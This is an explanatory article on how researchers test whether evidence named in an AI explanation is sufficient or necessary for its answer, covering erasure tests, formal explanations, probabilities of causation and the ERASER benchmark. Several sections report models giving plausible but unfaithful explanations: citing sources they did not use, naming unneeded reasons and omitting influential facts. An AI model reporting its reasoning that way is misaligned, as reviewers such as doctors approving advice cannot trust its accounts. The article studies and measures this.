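# Sufficient and necessary evidence in AI explanations

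## What does it mean for evidence to be sufficient or necessary for an AI's answer?

AI systems that advise people often explain their advice by pointing to evidence, such as highlighted words in a document, a cited source or a few sentences of reasoning. This evidence is sufficient if it would produce the answer by itself, and necessary if the answer would change without it. Researchers use these two properties to check whether an explanation matches how the system reached its answer, which matters most where a person has to approve the advice, as in medicine, lending and law.

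For example, suppose a hospital's AI assistant reads patients' records and suggests drug doses. For one patient, it recommends a lower dose than usual. The record contains two lab reports from different weeks, A and B, which both show poor kidney function. It also contains a dosing guideline, G, under which doctors should lower the dose of this drug when the kidneys work poorly. The assistant's explanation names all three documents.

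A tester can check whether report A and the guideline are sufficient by giving the assistant only those two documents. If it still recommends the lower dose, they are sufficient. The tester can then check whether the guideline is necessary by giving the assistant the whole record except the guideline. If the assistant now suggests the usual dose, the guideline was necessary. Removing only report A would probably not change the recommendation, because report B shows the same problem. Researchers call this redundancy. Neither report is necessary by itself because the other can still show the problem.

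Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran tests like these on eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, a model read 18 facts about a client, chose one of 13 financial advisors, and named the three facts that most influenced its choice. To score a fact for necessity, the researchers replaced its value with a very different one and counted how often the model picked another advisor. To score it for sufficiency, they kept that fact, masked the other 17, and counted how often the model picked the same advisor again. The rankings of the named facts by these two scores agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 across the models, so a fact that scored high for necessity was often not the one that scored highest for sufficiency.

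A sufficiency test always keeps part of the input. Pawar and colleagues kept the list of advisors, since no model could choose without it, and the hospital's tester would have to keep the question and the name of the drug. The result also depends on what the model learned in training. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) measures how sufficient evidence is by the probability that a particular model, given that evidence, answers correctly. In the hospital test, evidence is sufficient if the model gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Under either definition, evidence can be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. A model that learned the dosing guideline in training might recommend the lower dose from report A alone, while another might also need the guideline in its input.

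### Support and use

A pharmacist who checks the recommendation might disagree that report A is sufficient, because a lab value without a dosing rule does not justify any particular dose. This does not contradict the tester, since the pharmacist wants to know whether the evidence justifies the recommendation to a reader, and the tester wants to know whether it produces the recommendation in the model. It helps to call the justification *support* and to keep "sufficient" and "necessary" for what happens in the model. Tests of sufficiency and necessity are two ways to find out whether, and how, the model used the evidence.

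Support and use can each occur without the other, as four versions of the case show.

| | The model used the evidence | The model did not use the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence supports the recommendation** | The assistant lowers the dose because of report A and the guideline, and cites both. | The assistant suggests the lower dose of this drug whatever the record holds. It cites report A, which does justify the lower dose under the guideline. |
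| **The evidence does not support the recommendation** | The heading "Renal Clinic" on a letter about visitor parking tips the assistant towards the lower dose. | The assistant cites a normal chest X-ray and would give the same answer without it. |

Evidence that supports an answer without having produced it is the hardest to catch, because a reader who checks it finds that it does support the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with a question about the capital of Germany. A model may have learned in training that the answer is Berlin, and then cite a document that happens to agree. A model that took the answer from the document would print the same text. As Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) point out in *Cited but Unused*, a citation implies both that the source backs up what the model wrote and that the model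 took it from there.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "attribution". In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observed that two research communities were using it for different things. One looked for sources that support an output, which they named corroborative attribution, and the other looked for training documents that influenced it, which they named contributive attribution. They argued that some work needs both. For example, a lawyer with a machine-drafted contract wants sources showing that it complies with local law, and may also want to know which documents the draft borrowed from.

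Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. A person can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* recounts Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument from the evidence to the same conclusion. The argument alone could not have persuaded him, because he badly wants the culprit to have been found. Lehrer's example relies on the intuition that the argument still justifies the lawyer's belief. The philosopher Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing if the cards alone determined the belief.

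The cause of the assistant's suggestion can matter even when report A justifies the dose. A hospital reviewer could side with Lehrer and disagree, and for this patient the cause may not matter. But an assistant that suggests the lower dose whatever the record contains will also suggest it for the next patient, whose kidneys are healthy. Checking the first patient's lab report would not have revealed that.

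### The forms that evidence takes

Researchers often use the term *rationale* for the part of the input, or the text written by the model, that is offered as the reason for an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three common forms. A highlight explanation marks the parts of the input that mattered most, such as the words "reduced kidney function" in report A. A separate method usually computes the highlights, for example by deleting words one at a time and recording how the output changes. A natural language explanation gives the reason in ordinary sentences. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a chain of thought can affect the answer because the model reads its own earlier words as it continues, but it may not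 do so in every case.

Citations and retrieved passages are also evidence. A language model holds a great deal of information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This *parametric knowledge* stops growing when training ends, so it won't include a guideline that a hospital revised last month. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, is a common remedy. The system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question, by matching words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. It adds the best matches to the model's input along with the question, and the model then writes its answer.

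The retrieved passages add to the model's parametric knowledge but don't replace it, so an answer may come from either source or both. Passages can also affect an answer without being cited: if a system retrieves five passages and cites one, the other four may still have had an effect.

Many measurements in this field use the probability that a model gives to an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. A tester with access to those probabilities can use them to measure how strongly the model favours the answer "lower dose". *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) uses P(y | x) for the probability of output y given only the question x, and P(y | x, d) for its probability given both the question and a retrieved document d. The difference between the two is one indication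 of what the document contributed.

Probabilities are more informative than the answer alone, because deleting a passage can greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing its answer. The comparison has to track a single answer, so the tester changes the input but keeps scoring the model's original answer, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. This method cannot be used with many of the strongest commercial models. Abbas and colleagues worked with open models because they needed token probabilities with and without the retrieved passages, and closed frontier models do not expose those probabilities. Others, such as Pawar and colleagues, count answers over repeated runs instead.

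### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish two standards for judging any explanation. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its answer. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since legal consequences depend on it.

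An explanation can be convincing but unfaithful, because the reasons that convince the reader may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. "The kidneys are working poorly, so the dose should be lower" persuades a doctor because it is good medicine. It would persuade her just as well if the model's answer had depended on the parking letter. Some systems separate the explanation from the model's reasons by design. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a component that learns from human-written explanations to produce a text for each of a model's decisions. Training rewards the component for sounding like a person with good reasons, but nothing guarantees that those were the model's reasons.

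An explanation can also be faithful and quite unconvincing. "I lowered the dose because of the heading on a parking letter" would alarm any doctor, and would be very useful to her. (Wallat and colleagues use a narrower notion for citations. They call a citation faithful only if the document both influenced the statement and supports it, so the parking letter could never qualify.)

Explanations can improve people's decisions without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misstate what the model had relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to rate faithfulness by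 inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, and they would rather measure how faithful it is than pass or fail it.

Tests on medical questions suggest that much of the evidence a model names may not be necessary for its answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. In one case, about a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, removing the heart defect changed the answer but removing the facial features did not. Overall, 23.3% of the named concepts changed the answer when removed. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful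 or Just Plausible?*, had three commercial models quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning. Blanking out those quotations one at a time changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

These figures show that a reader cannot assume each reason in a fluent medical explanation was necessary for the answer, but a reason may have been used even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. Bolla and colleagues label the newborn's facial features "cited-but-unused", but the heart defect and the other findings may have been enough without them. In the hospital case, removing reports A and B one at a time would likewise make both look unused, even if the assistant had relied on both. Afolabi and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound.

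### What a reviewer can see

The doctor who has to approve the lower dose sees the recommendation and the evidence that the assistant named. She can open the lab reports, read the guideline and confirm that they support the dose. She cannot see how the assistant got from the record to the recommendation, or whether something missing from the explanation, such as the parking letter, influenced the result.

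Omissions of this kind are common in the tests by Pawar and colleagues. In 57.6% of the advisor recommendations, at least one fact the model left out scored higher for necessity than the lowest-scoring of the three facts it named, and for sufficiency the figure was 58.1%. In a second task, where models rated the risk of prompts containing at most four risky elements, the rates fell to 25.8% and 8.9%, partly because there was less to leave out. A hospital record contains far more facts that a model could leave out than either task. Pawar and colleagues advise treating a model's stated reasons as claims to test, but the doctor can test only some of them by reading. To learn whether the assistant used report A, someone has to rerun the assistant on an altered record.

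## Can evidence be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse?

Both can happen, as some invented numbers for the hospital case show. Suppose the tester records the probability that the assistant gives to "lower the dose" for every combination of lab report A, lab report B and guideline G.

| Documents in the input | Probability of "lower the dose" |
|---|---|
| A, B and G | 0.95 |
| A and G | 0.95 |
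| B and G | 0.95 |
| A and B | 0.30 |
| A alone | 0.28 |
| B alone | 0.28 |
| G alone | 0.20 |
| None | 0.15 |

Suppose the assistant recommends the lower dose whenever this probability is at least 0.5. A set of documents is then sufficient if it gives a probability of at least 0.5 by itself. The three sufficient sets are {A, G}, {B, G} and {A, B, G}. Only the first two are minimal, meaning that removing any document would make them insufficient. The third would still be sufficient if either report, A or B, were removed.

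Now the tester starts from the full record and removes documents. Removing G lowers the probability to 0.30, and removing both lab reports lowers it to 0.20, so either removal changes the recommendation. Removing only one lab report leaves the probability at 0.95. The minimal sets whose removal changes the recommendation are therefore {G} and {A, B}.

The guideline is necessary but not sufficient. The assistant doesn't recommend the lower dose without it, but the probability of that recommendation is only 0.20 when the guideline is the only document. Once the guideline is included, report A is sufficient but not necessary. Adding it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.95, which is enough for the recommendation, but removing it from the full record changes nothing. A whole sufficient set can also be unnecessary if the record contains another sufficient set that shares no document with it.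 For example, if the record held a second copy of the guideline, the tester could remove report A and one copy of the guideline and still get the lower dose.

Leave-one-out testing removes one document at a time and scores it by how much the probability falls. It gives the guideline 0.65 and each lab report zero. Yet removing both reports together lowers the probability by 0.75, more than removing the guideline does.

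Overlap like this is common in retrieval, where the documents collected for a single query tend to repeat one another (*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, 2026). *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources of an AI-written search answer by how well each supports the answer, not by whether the model used it. It allows for sources that supply different pieces of information and for sources that are alternatives for the same piece. The guideline and a lab report supply different pieces, while the two lab reports overlap. Overlap also occurs outside retrieval, for instance when either of two debts would have been enough to get a loan application rejected.

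Sufficiency and necessity also depend on the threshold. If it were 0.25 instead of 0.5, either lab report would be sufficient by itself, and the guideline would no longer be necessary.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive reasons

Researchers who apply formal logic to classifiers have exact versions of these sets. They describe an input as a list of features, each with a value. A *sufficient reason*, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction: as long as they keep their values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features for which some change, with everything else held fixed, produces a different prediction. For a classifier f, an input x and a set of features S, the two conditions are:

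- S is sufficient if f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for **every** possible input z.
- S is contrastive if f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for **some** possible input z.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa, so either family determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection.

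The hospital case shows why. Removing documents changes the answer only if the remaining documents are insufficient, which requires removing at least one document from every minimal sufficient set. To do that for {A, G} and {B, G}, the tester can remove either G or both A and B. These are the two sets found above, {G} and {A, B}. In the other direction, a set that contains at least one document from each of {G} and {A, B} must include G and at least one report, so the smallest such sets are {A, G} and {B, G}.

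Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, discuss a larger example, a classifier that admits applicants to an academic program. An applicant must satisfy five conditions:

- a pass in the entrance exam or good grades;
- a pass in the exam or a rich hometown;
- a pass in the exam or work experience;
- a first application or a rich hometown;
- for first-time applicants, good grades or work experience.

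An applicant called Luna has applied before, passed the exam, and has good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. The classifier admits her, and there are four sufficient reasons:

- exam, grades and hometown;
- exam, work experience and hometown;
- exam, earlier application and hometown;
- grades, work experience and hometown.

The minimal hitting sets of these four sufficient reasons are {hometown}, {exam, grades}, {exam, work experience} and {earlier application, grades, work experience}. Changing every feature in any one of these sets breaks one of the five conditions, so the classifier would reject her. Her hometown is in all four sufficient reasons, and Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased because she would not have been admitted without it. A leave-one-out test would identify her hometown as important, but not her exam result, grades or work experience.

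The theorem can also reveal a missing explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, they give {short, new thread} as the only sufficient reason for "reads". But the tree would predict "skips" if the thread were a follow-up and the author unknown, so {thread, author} is a contrastive explanation, and {length} is another. {short, known author} is a second minimal hitting set of these two, so it should also be sufficient. The tree's rules confirm this, since the tree predicts "reads" for every short item by a known author.

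### What "necessary" means for one feature and for a set

Darwiche and Ji call contrastive explanations "necessary reasons", a term that is easy to misread. In their sense, {Exam, grades} is a necessary reason for Luna's admission because she needed to pass the exam or have good grades. She did not need both.

Even changing every feature in the set may not change the decision if a feature has more than two values. In another of Darwiche and Ji's examples, a classifier rejects an applicant with a medium grade average and a failed essay, and those two features form a necessary reason. If the applicant instead passes the essay, the decision is reversed with a high average but not with a low one. For this reason, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, propose a stronger kind of explanation. It specifies the new values and the features that must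 stay the same, which together guarantee a different prediction.

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses stricter terms for single features. A feature is *necessary* if it belongs to every sufficient reason, and *relevant* if it belongs to at least one. In the hospital case, the guideline is necessary and the lab reports are relevant. The paper proves that a feature is necessary if and only if the prediction could change when that feature varies and all the others stay fixed. Leave-one-out is therefore a good test of whether a feature is indispensable, but a feature that fails the test may still matter.

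In one of their examples, a classifier has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. When all four are 1, any two of the first three form a sufficient reason, so no single feature is necessary. Changing any one feature leaves the output the same, so this test can't distinguish the three features the classifier depends on from the fourth, which it ignores. For monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class, Huang and colleagues showed that necessity can be decided quickly but that deciding relevance is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

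### How necessary and how sufficient?

The logical definitions give a yes or a no, but a cause can also be more or less likely to have made a difference. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities that measure this. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), a paper from 2000 reissued online, showed how to estimate them from data. Let X = 1 if the possible cause is present and Y = 1 if the outcome occurs. Y(1) is the outcome that would occur with the cause, and Y(0) is the outcome that would occur without it.

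- The probability of necessity is PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Among cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred, it is the share in which the outcome would not have occurred without the cause.
- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Among cases where neither occurred, it is the share in which the cause would have produced the outcome.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is PNS = P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0), the share of all cases in which the outcome follows the cause both ways.

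An identity links them:

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS

It holds because, in every case where the outcome would occur with the cause but not without it, the cause and outcome were either both present or both absent.

Suppose the assistant has no threshold and instead picks its answer at random with the probabilities in the table. The tester runs it 200 times on a record with both lab reports, adding the guideline in 100 runs chosen at random. The assistant recommends the lower dose in 95 of the runs with the guideline and in 30 of the runs without it. If the guideline never turns a lower-dose answer into a usual-dose one, then about 30 of the 95 runs would have given the lower dose anyway, and the other 65 or so gave it only because of the guideline.

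- PNS = 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65
- PN = 0.65 / 0.95 ≈ 0.68
- PS = 0.65 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.93

The identity holds for these numbers, since 0.475 × 0.68 + 0.35 × 0.93 ≈ 0.65. Without the assumption that the guideline never works in reverse, Tian and Pearl's formulas give only ranges, which here are 0.68 to 0.74 for PN and 0.93 to 1 for PS.

For report A, the result of the same calculation depends on what else is in the record. If the guideline is the only other document, A has a PN of 0.79 and a PS of 0.94. If report B is also there, both are zero, because A no longer makes any difference. PS therefore does not solve the problem of redundancy, although its name might suggest that it does.

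PN and PS can differ greatly. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 1.6% of patients died with it and 1.4% without it. When patients chose for themselves, 0.2% of those who took the drug died, compared with 2.8% of those who avoided it. Half of these patients avoided the drug, so deaths among them came to 1.4% of the whole group. That equals the share who would die if nobody took the drug, so everyone who would have died without it had avoided it. Anyone who took it and died would otherwise have lived, so the drug was certainly necessary for the man's death and PN is 1. The experiment alone would have suggested a PN of 0.125. If the drug never prevents a death, PS is only 0.002, meaning that the drug would have killed about 0.2% of the patients who avoided it and survived.

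These formulas apply to causes and outcomes with two values. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends the bounds to more than two values, which an assistant choosing among several doses would require.

### One framework for several methods

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) showed that several popular explanation methods measure the same quantities in different ways. The user chooses a model, a range of inputs to compare, a list of conditions that might explain the model's answer, and an order of preference among them, usually with simpler ones first. A condition's sufficiency is how often inputs that meet it get the answer, and its necessity is how often inputs that get the answer meet it. Statisticians call these measures precision and recall.

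We can apply this to the hospital case by using the 0.5 threshold again and counting the eight rows of the table equally. The assistant recommends the lower dose in three of them.

| Condition | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains G | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| The input contains A and G | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| The input contains A | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Report A now has a necessity of two-thirds, although leave-one-out gave it zero, because the comparison includes inputs without report B. Pearl's PN instead measures, in Watson and colleagues' terms, whether removing the evidence is sufficient for the opposite answer. Pearl has no counterpart to their recall measure.

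Other explanation methods can also be described in terms of sufficiency. Anchors looks for a rule under which the prediction nearly always holds, and the precision it reports is the rule's sufficiency. Counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income", identify the smallest change that is sufficient for another outcome. A feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is how much the feature raises the model's output when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. Watson and colleagues proved that each of these increases is an increase in sufficiency.

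In the hospital case, the Shapley values are 0.46 for the guideline and 0.17 for each lab report, which add up to the total rise from 0.15 to 0.95. This credits the reports more fairly than leave-one-out does. But the three numbers don't show that the assistant needs the guideline and that either report can replace the other. Watson and colleagues prefer to list the minimal sufficient conditions, with a score for how much of the outcome they cover together. On 100 cases from a German credit dataset, their procedure always found conditions that met a sufficiency target of 0.9, whereas Anchors missed the target in 14% of cases.

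### Looking for one set that is both

Someone who wants a single explanation could look for a small set of features that is both sufficient and necessary. Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, turned this into an optimization problem. They measure how far a set is from being sufficient by the gap between the model's original output and its average output when given only that set. They measure how far it is from being necessary by the gap between the output without the set and the *baseline*, the average output when the model is given none of the input's features. They then search for the set within a size limit that has the lowest weighted average of the two gaps.

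In the hospital case, the baseline is 0.15. Keeping only {A, G} gives 0.95, so the sufficiency gap is zero. Removing both leaves only report B, which gives 0.28, a necessity gap of 0.13. With equal weights, the average of the two gaps is 0.065. {B, G} has the same score, while {A, B} scores 0.35 and {G} scores 0.45. {A, G} and {B, G} therefore tie for the best score under a limit of two documents. Under a limit of three, the whole record is best because both its gaps are zero. The guideline alone scores poorly because removing it leaves the probability at 0.30, which is low enough to change the recommendation but still twice the baseline.

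Bharti and colleagues tested the idea by comparing several methods on 20 brain CT scans in which a neural network had detected bleeding. The sufficient regions covered one or two of the bleeds in a scan but never all of them, while the necessary regions covered at least part of every bleed. One patient had bleeds in both frontal lobes. The sufficient region included only those on the left, since they were enough for the network to detect bleeding, but the necessary region had to include both sides. A doctor who saw only the sufficient region would not learn that the network had also responded to the right side.

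However, masking the necessary region in that scan may not have changed the diagnosis. It lowered the network's output to about 0.64, the output for an average image, and that would still count as bleeding at a threshold of 0.5. Standard highlighting methods, including Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, often found sufficient regions in these scans, but none found necessary ones.

### Which alternatives count?

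Every definition so far compares the actual input with versions in which some of the evidence is changed, and the result can depend on which changes the tester allows. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three options. The tester can replace the rest of the input with a fixed filler, such as a blank or a mask, much as the ERASER benchmark for text classifiers deletes words. The tester can draw replacements at random from realistic data and require the model's answer to stay the same with high probability. Or the tester can require the answer to stay the same for every replacement within some range, which suits safety-critical systems.

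The choice of test can affect whether evidence counts as redundant. Suppose that the assistant goes back to the usual dose whenever either lab report shows healthy kidneys. Deleting report B still leaves the lower dose, so {A, G} passes the first kind of test. But replacing B with a healthy result changes the recommendation, so {A, G} fails the third. Under the third test, the only sufficient set is {A, B, G}, so by the hitting-set theorem each document is necessary by itself. Deleting B tests whether the assistant needed it, while replacing it with a healthy result tests whether the assistant would have responded to a different result. Pawar and colleagues' necessity test is closer to the replacement test, because it replaced a fact with a very different one.

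Some replacements could never occur. For example, if a record lists both a kidney measurement and the disease stage that doctors calculate from it, a realistic test cannot change one without changing the other. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) showed in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring such links between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations.

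Fixed fillers can also break the hitting-set argument's assumption that adding evidence to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. The assumption is true by definition if the prediction has to hold for every replacement. Watson and colleagues trained a network to classify film reviews, and it correctly labelled "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. The word "choose" was enough for a negative prediction when fillers replaced all the other words. But replacing only "better" with a filler made the prediction positive. So the list of minimal sufficient sets does not always show which removals will change the prediction, and the tester has to try the removals as well.

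Random replacements have the same problem. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) confirmed that fixing more features can lower the probability that a single prediction holds. They found that this does not happen when the probability is averaged over all inputs. If the replacements come from a fixed dataset, a computer can efficiently find a minimal sufficient set for this average, even for a neural network. The same task for a single prediction is NP-hard, but a doctor reviewing one patient's dose needs an explanation of a single prediction.

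### The cost of exact answers

With three documents, the tester needed only eight runs to fill in the table. Each additional document doubles that number, so testing the 18 facts in Pawar and colleagues' advisor task would take 262,144 runs, and testing 40 passages would take about a trillion.

Finding one minimal sufficient set takes much less work, provided that adding evidence never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The tester tries dropping each document in turn and puts it back if the answer changes. Starting with report A, the tester can drop A but has to keep B and G, which leaves {B, G}. Starting with report B leaves {A, G}. Which report appears in the explanation depends on the order, and a reader who sees only one of the sets would not know that there was another.

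Finding the *smallest* sufficient set is harder. Barceló and colleagues, in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), proved that this is easy for perceptrons, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, but NP-complete for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. For neural networks, even checking that one proposed set guarantees the prediction is co-NP-complete, because the check has to cover every combination of values the other features could take. With a fixed filler, the check takes a single run. But Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that even then, finding the smallest set is NP-complete and closely approximating its size is hard.

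These results describe the worst case. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that researchers give up too easily because of them, since modern logic solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. Researchers have also made progress with neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation by starting with a much smaller version of the network and adding detail only where the proof needs it. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, report that their method, which does not depend on the order in which it considers features, produces smaller explanations in less time than an earlier method on medium-sized to large networks.

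A tester who only wants to avoid overlooking the lab reports can use a simpler method, removing documents in pairs as well as one at a time. With three documents this takes three extra runs, one of which shows that A and B matter together. With 18 facts there are 153 pairs, which is still manageable. But if a third lab report had shown the same kidney problem, removing any two would have left the third in place, and the tester would also have had to try removing the 816 groups of three.

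## How do NLP benchmarks measure both properties by deleting text?

In the hospital case, a tester can try every combination of the three documents. A film review has hundreds of words, too many to test every combination, so researchers in natural language processing (NLP) usually test only the set of words that a model or an explanation method selects as the rationale. They call a test that deletes those words, or keeps only those words, an *erasure test*. The best-known scores come from the ERASER benchmark, which built on earlier work with models that select their own rationales.

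### Models that choose their own rationales

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two neural networks together on beer reviews. The first network reads a review and selects some of its words. The second sees only the selected words and predicts the reviewer's rating for one aspect of the beer, such as its appearance. Training minimizes the sum of three quantities:

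- the squared error of the predicted rating;
- the number of selected words, multiplied by a weight;
- the number of places where the selection starts or stops, multiplied by a second weight.

The first quantity pushes the rationale to be sufficient, the second keeps it short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. Training used no human rationales. For appearance, the first network selected 14% of the words, and 96% of these came from sentences that people had labelled as describing the beer's appearance. A comparison model that chose words by their attention weights reached 81%.

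This training ignored the words left out. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this allows a failure they call degeneration. Suppose the first network always selects the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. The second network can then predict the label from the word's position, so the rationale is short and perfectly sufficient but doesn't explain why the text is negative or positive. They saw something close to this in practice. For a review that compared a beer to swamp water, one model's rationale consisted of a full stop, the word "looks" and the word "no" twice.

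To fix this, they added a third network, which tries to predict the label from the leftover words, and trained the first network to make those predictions fail. A good rationale then has to be sufficient and clearly more informative than the leftover text. They tested this on a version of the first network that was especially prone to degeneration because it received a predicted label as an extra input. On reviews of appearance alone, adding the third network lowered the accuracy of predictions from the leftover words from 85.8% to 73.6%, while accuracy from the rationale fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. The leftover words were still informative, since guessing would be right about half the time.

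### ERASER's datasets and human rationales

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) created *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) to make such methods comparable. They collected seven datasets in which people had marked the text that supports each label, and converted them to one format.

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | Share of text marked | Human agreement (κ) |
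|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Does a clinical trial report that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome? | 4,761 | 1.3% | not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does the text support or refute a claim? | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
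| MultiRC | Is this answer to a reading question true? | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Choose the answer to a common-sense question | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The share of text marked refers to the training data.

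People often stop highlighting once they have marked enough to justify the label, so their rationales may be sufficient but leave out other evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid annotators to mark *all* the evidence in some documents from three of the datasets. In the validation data for movie reviews, rationales covered about 7% of the text under the original instructions and 19% in the reviews where annotators marked all the evidence.

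ERASER has three measures of how well a model's rationale agrees with a human one. Suppose a person marks six words in a row, and the model selects four of them plus the word right after the sixth.

- **IOU F1** starts from intersection over union, the number of words that both selected divided by the number that either selected. Here it is 4/7, or 0.57. Anything above 0.5 counts as a match, and the benchmark calculates an F1 score from the matches. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
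- **Token F1** compares individual words. Precision is 4/5 and recall is 4/6, which gives an F1 of 0.73.
- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, is for methods that give every word an importance score. It is high if the words that people marked rank above the rest.

All three measure plausibility. To measure faithfulness, ERASER also includes two erasure scores.

### The two erasure scores

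Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its original answer when it sees the full input x, and let r be the rationale. The scores are:

- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r), where the model sees only the rationale;
- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r), where the model sees everything else.

A *lower* sufficiency score means the rationale is more sufficient, because the model's confidence fell less, while a higher comprehensiveness score means the rationale was more necessary. Either score can be negative, which means the model's confidence rose after part of the input was removed.

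The table compares two possible rationales from the hospital case, {A, G} and {A, B}. The assistant's confidence on the full record is 0.95.

| Rationale | Confidence with only the rationale | Confidence without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, G} | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.67 |
| {A, B} | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The two lab reports are the better explanation on comprehensiveness alone, but they are far from sufficient without the guideline. {A, G} is fully sufficient but scores slightly lower on comprehensiveness, because report B stays in the record when A and G are deleted. The whole record would score better than both, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.80, so comparisons are only fair between rationales of similar length.

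Length is also a problem for methods that score every word instead of selecting a set, because someone has to decide how many of the top-scoring words to keep. One option in ERASER is to keep as many words as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. DeYoung and colleagues call this average the "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC).

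Averaging makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose one method ranks the hospital documents G, A, B and another ranks them A, B, G, and the tester averages the scores for the top one and top two documents. The first ranking gets a comprehensiveness of 0.66 (the average of 0.65 and 0.67) and a sufficiency of about 0.38. The second gets a comprehensiveness of about 0.38 and a sufficiency of 0.66, which is worse on both measures, because it puts the guideline last.

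Yu and colleagues trained a new network on the leftover text, which shows whether the text still contains information about the label. ERASER instead reuses the original model, so its scores show whether that model still gives the same answer.

### What the first models scored

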